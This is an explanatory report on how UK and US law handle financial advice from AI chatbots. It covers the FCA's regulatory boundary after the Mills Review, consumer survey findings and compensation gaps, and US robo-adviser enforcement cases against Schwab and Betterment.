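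Some firms have also put their services inside ChatGPT. A customer who loses money there may not know whether to blame the financial firm, the developer or an AI agent acting for her. Mills wants firms to keep records they can audit and to offer clear ways to complain. Synapse's collapse showed how badly customers can fare when another company holds important records.

Supervising the developer as a "critical third party" would probably not help, because that regime is meant for failures that could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, not for a model that gives a few hundred people unsuitable advice. The firm could try to recover its losses from the developer, but standard supplier contracts set a low cap on such claims.

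### How a chatbot can fall outside the boundary

Under British law, a company needs a licence if it carries out a listed activity, such as advising on investments, by way of business. Anyone can give general guidance, such as explaining that shares are riskier than savings accounts, but recommending a particular fund to someone because of her circumstances is normally regulated advice. A chatbot can move from guidance to regulated advice within a conversation, especially if the user tells it her income, savings and plans.

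The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but says that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A start-up that designs and tests a model to give only pension advice may therefore need a licence, while the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that also answers pension questions does not.

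Licensed firms have a middle option called targeted support. It lets them make recommendations designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as savers who hold a lot of cash. Firms complained to Mills that they still cannot offer help as personal as a chatbot's without meeting the requirements for full advice.

| | Licensed adviser using AI | Targeted support | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
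| What the saver gets | A recommendation based on her circumstances | A recommendation designed for people like her | An answer based on what she typed |
| Main legal standard | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty | Targeted support rules and the Consumer Duty | General consumer law, perhaps negligence |
| Free ombudsman | Yes | Yes | No |
| If the company fails | Compensation scheme | Compensation scheme | A claim alongside other creditors |

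The house buyer could still sue the chatbot's developer for her £15,000, but a negligence claim for a purely financial loss would be hard to win against terms of use that deny responsibility for the advice.

### What consumers believe about their protection

Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults online for Mills between 21 and 29 April 2026. All had a current or savings account, as 98% of adults do. Quotas matched the sample to the population on characteristics such as age, region and whether people owned or rented their homes.

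| What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice | 26% (36% disagreed) |
| Knew there was no formal recourse if advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong | 40% |
| Would definitely or probably use AI that makes recommendations | 36% |
| Would definitely or probably use AI that acts but asks permission each time | 30% |
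| Would definitely or probably use AI that acts alone within pre-set instructions or goals | 20% |

The review's summary describes the 26% as people who trust these tools for financial advice, but the statement they agreed with also covered information. Someone might trust ChatGPT to explain a pension but not to choose one. The one in five who are open to AI making decisions were responding to a service most of them had never used. The FCA equates that share to 11 million adults, but this figure measures interest and does not forecast use.

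The finding about recourse is more relevant to liability. The other 60% included both people who did not know and people who wrongly believed they had protection. Confusion also seems common among young investors. In July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. EconoTimes reports that about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help, and that 44% of younger respondents wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives the second figure as 40%.

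Estimates of how many people use AI for their finances vary much more. In the Yonder survey, 16% of people who had done at least one financial task had used AI to help. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* cites a 2025 index in which 56% of adults had used AI for financial advice in the past year. The two surveys probably counted different things as financial help, so neither figure shows how many people have made an important decision because of a chatbot.

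In the survey, 32% of respondents said clear protection if something went wrong would make them more willing to use AI for their finances, slightly more than chose evidence of accuracy. This suggests some demand for a service that takes on liability. But another 24% said nothing would persuade them, and respondents were not asked how much they would pay for protection.

### The people who get no advice

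Only 9% of British adults use traditional financial advice in a given year. For most of the rest, the practical alternative to a chatbot is an internet search, a relative or no help at all. This is the main argument for giving people direct access to financial chatbots, and it resembles the case for letting people without lawyers use legal chatbots.

Some of the potential benefit could come from advice that carries little risk. Mills reports that savers hold about £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Each extra percentage point of interest would earn them £3 billion a year. A chatbot can explain how to find a better savings account without recommending any investment, and an error would usually cost the saver little.

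Riskier decisions are harder to judge. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about their investments. Ninety gain £300 each, and ten receive bad advice and lose £2,000 each. The group gains £27,000 and loses £20,000, so direct access leaves it £7,000 better off. A licensed firm could compensate those ten by charging every customer £200. The group's total gain would be the same, but nobody would lose more than £200. If running the licensed service cost more than another £70 per customer, the group would be worse off than with no advice.

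The 9% figure also does not show that everyone else needs an adviser, since some people have little to invest and others manage well alone. Access to a chatbot does not guarantee good help either. Debt advisers told Mills that they had to steer some clients back to a safer course after general AI tools gave those clients wrong information. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk argues that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap unless it understands the client.

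### Whether some chatbot answers are already regulated advice

The FCA may not need a new boundary to act against the worst AI answers. For *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Fatchett, a solicitor, asked several widely available AI models for financial advice. The FCA's position is that the models' users are not receiving regulated advice, and Fatchett argues that this position "deserves serious scrutiny".

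The legal definition partly supports him. It covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most licensed firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, but the older, wider definition still applies to businesses without a licence. An unlicensed developer could therefore be giving regulated advice where a bank would not. The developer would also struggle to argue that it is not acting by way of business if its chatbot tells a paying subscriber to buy a named fund.

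A House of Lords committee asked the FCA whether companies such as OpenAI should come within the regulatory boundary. According to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, the FCA's David Geale replied that the key distinction is that consumers cannot currently carry out transactions through the AI. Price comparison websites, by contrast, earn money from what their users do.

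Arranging a transaction and advising on one are separate regulated activities, so a company can give regulated advice without selling anything. But the distinction is becoming less clear. Mills notes that the American investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers trade through their own AI agents. Geale accepted that AI agents could change the position.

A developer would have other defences, such as arguing that its software only provides information in response to a user's questions. No British court appears to have decided the point. If Fatchett is right, developers could be committing a crime by carrying on a regulated activity without a licence. They might respond by blocking questions about investments, which would take help away from people who have no adviser. A ruling against a developer would not by itself let users go to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme,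 which generally cover licensed firms.

### What has become of the proposed boundary review

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose AI tools within three to six months. The review would examine how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. It would also cover how the advice boundary works in a conversation, and when a general tool is acting by way of business. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it where it is.

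He gave three reasons. Companies outside the boundary may increasingly influence people's decisions without the protections that apply inside it. Licensed firms may face unfair competition from companies with fewer obligations. And developers may start earning money from referrals or paid placement, so that a business much like a regulated broker becomes established before regulators respond.

For the longer term, Mills suggested giving the FCA more power over companies it does not license. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets HM Treasury put a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. The FCA could use it, for instance, to control how chatbots present investments that companies have paid to promote. But such rules would not necessarily give users access to the ombudsman.

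The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the FCA "will" carry out the boundary review, although Mills only recommended that it consider doing so. The FCA does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, but the suggested period runs until 6 January 2027.

On 19 October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to EconoTimes, she announced that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. However, Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the answer is "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. She asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers on financial information and advice, without setting a deadline.

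Disclaimers cost almost nothing and could correct the mistaken belief that regulation covers chatbots. But they provide no compensation for losses, and a house buyer who had read a prominent warning would know more about her risk but might have a weaker claim for compensation.

The FCA also published examples of good and poor AI practice for licensed firms. The examples add no new requirements, but they confirm that firms remain responsible for AI that other companies supply. For now, the FCA is clarifying licensed firms' duties to their customers and asking developers to warn their own customers.

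### American robo-advisers

The United States has more experience with regulated automated advice. Robo-advisers, online services that use software to choose and manage a customer's investments, became popular in the 2010s. They generally register as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. In 2017 SEC staff confirmed that robo-advisers owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers, which includes putting clients' interests first.

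Charles Schwab's robo-adviser became the main test of that duty. Schwab launched it in 2015 with no advisory fee, but kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash. An affiliated bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that Schwab had told clients it set the cash level to produce the best returns, although Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions.

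Holding cash can cost a client more than an ordinary advisory fee. A client who keeps 10% of her $100,000 in cash loses $500 a year if she could have earned 5 percentage points more by investing that cash. An advisory fee of 0.25% on the full $100,000 would cost her $250.

In June 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The total was $52 million in profits and interest plus a $135 million penalty, and the SEC set up a fund to pass the money to affected clients. Clients therefore received compensation without having to discover the problem or sue, but the conduct had ended in November 2018, more than three years before the settlement.

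Registration made it easier to hold Schwab to account, because registered advisers have to describe their services in formal disclosures, and the SEC could compare those with the company's internal analysis. The Schwab companies were registered throughout, so registration did not prevent the harm. The case also does not isolate the effect of registration, because the law against misleading clients applies to unregistered advisers too. Schwab could easily afford to pay, but a small robo-adviser might not be able to.

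The case of Betterment, another robo-adviser, is closer than Schwab's to the risk from a faulty AI model, because it involved software errors rather than a problem of loyalty. Betterment offered to sell clients' losing investments at times that would reduce their tax bills, but coding errors and undisclosed limits meant that some clients missed out. The SEC found that more than 25,000 accounts had lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, but in 2023 Betterment agreed to pay $9 million for distribution to affected clients. A regulator can therefore be especially useful when one fault causes many small losses.

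American clients who act without the SEC have weaker rights than the fiduciary duty suggests. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the federal law on investment advisers. They can ask a court to cancel the contract and return what they paid, but this would have been little help to Schwab's clients, who had paid no advisory fee. They can also bring claims under state law, often in private arbitration. British clients can sue directly for unsuitable advice or take a complaint to a free ombudsman.

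US law is also unclear about whether a chatbot counts as an investment adviser, which it defines as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters did not need to register. A chatbot's answer is less like a newsletter if it depends on the user's age, savings and plans.

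### Lenders that use another company's AI

American lenders cannot avoid responsibility by buying a model from someone else. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a model too complex to explain does not excuse them from this duty. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance on other subjects, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute. In 2023 federal banking regulators similarly told banks that using a supplier does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

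Lenders' liability gives them a reason to demand information from suppliers. If a supplier's model returns only a score, the lender cannot tell the applicant whether the problem was her income, her debts or an error in her file. It has to find out or buy a different model. This pressure can influence how developers design their products, although a small lender may have little bargaining power.

Unlike the clients of investment advisers, applicants can also sue for damages under the federal statute, including punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. A refused applicant also gets a letter, and so knows about the refusal and which company made it. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad investment advice gets no such letter and may take years to realise the advice was wrong.
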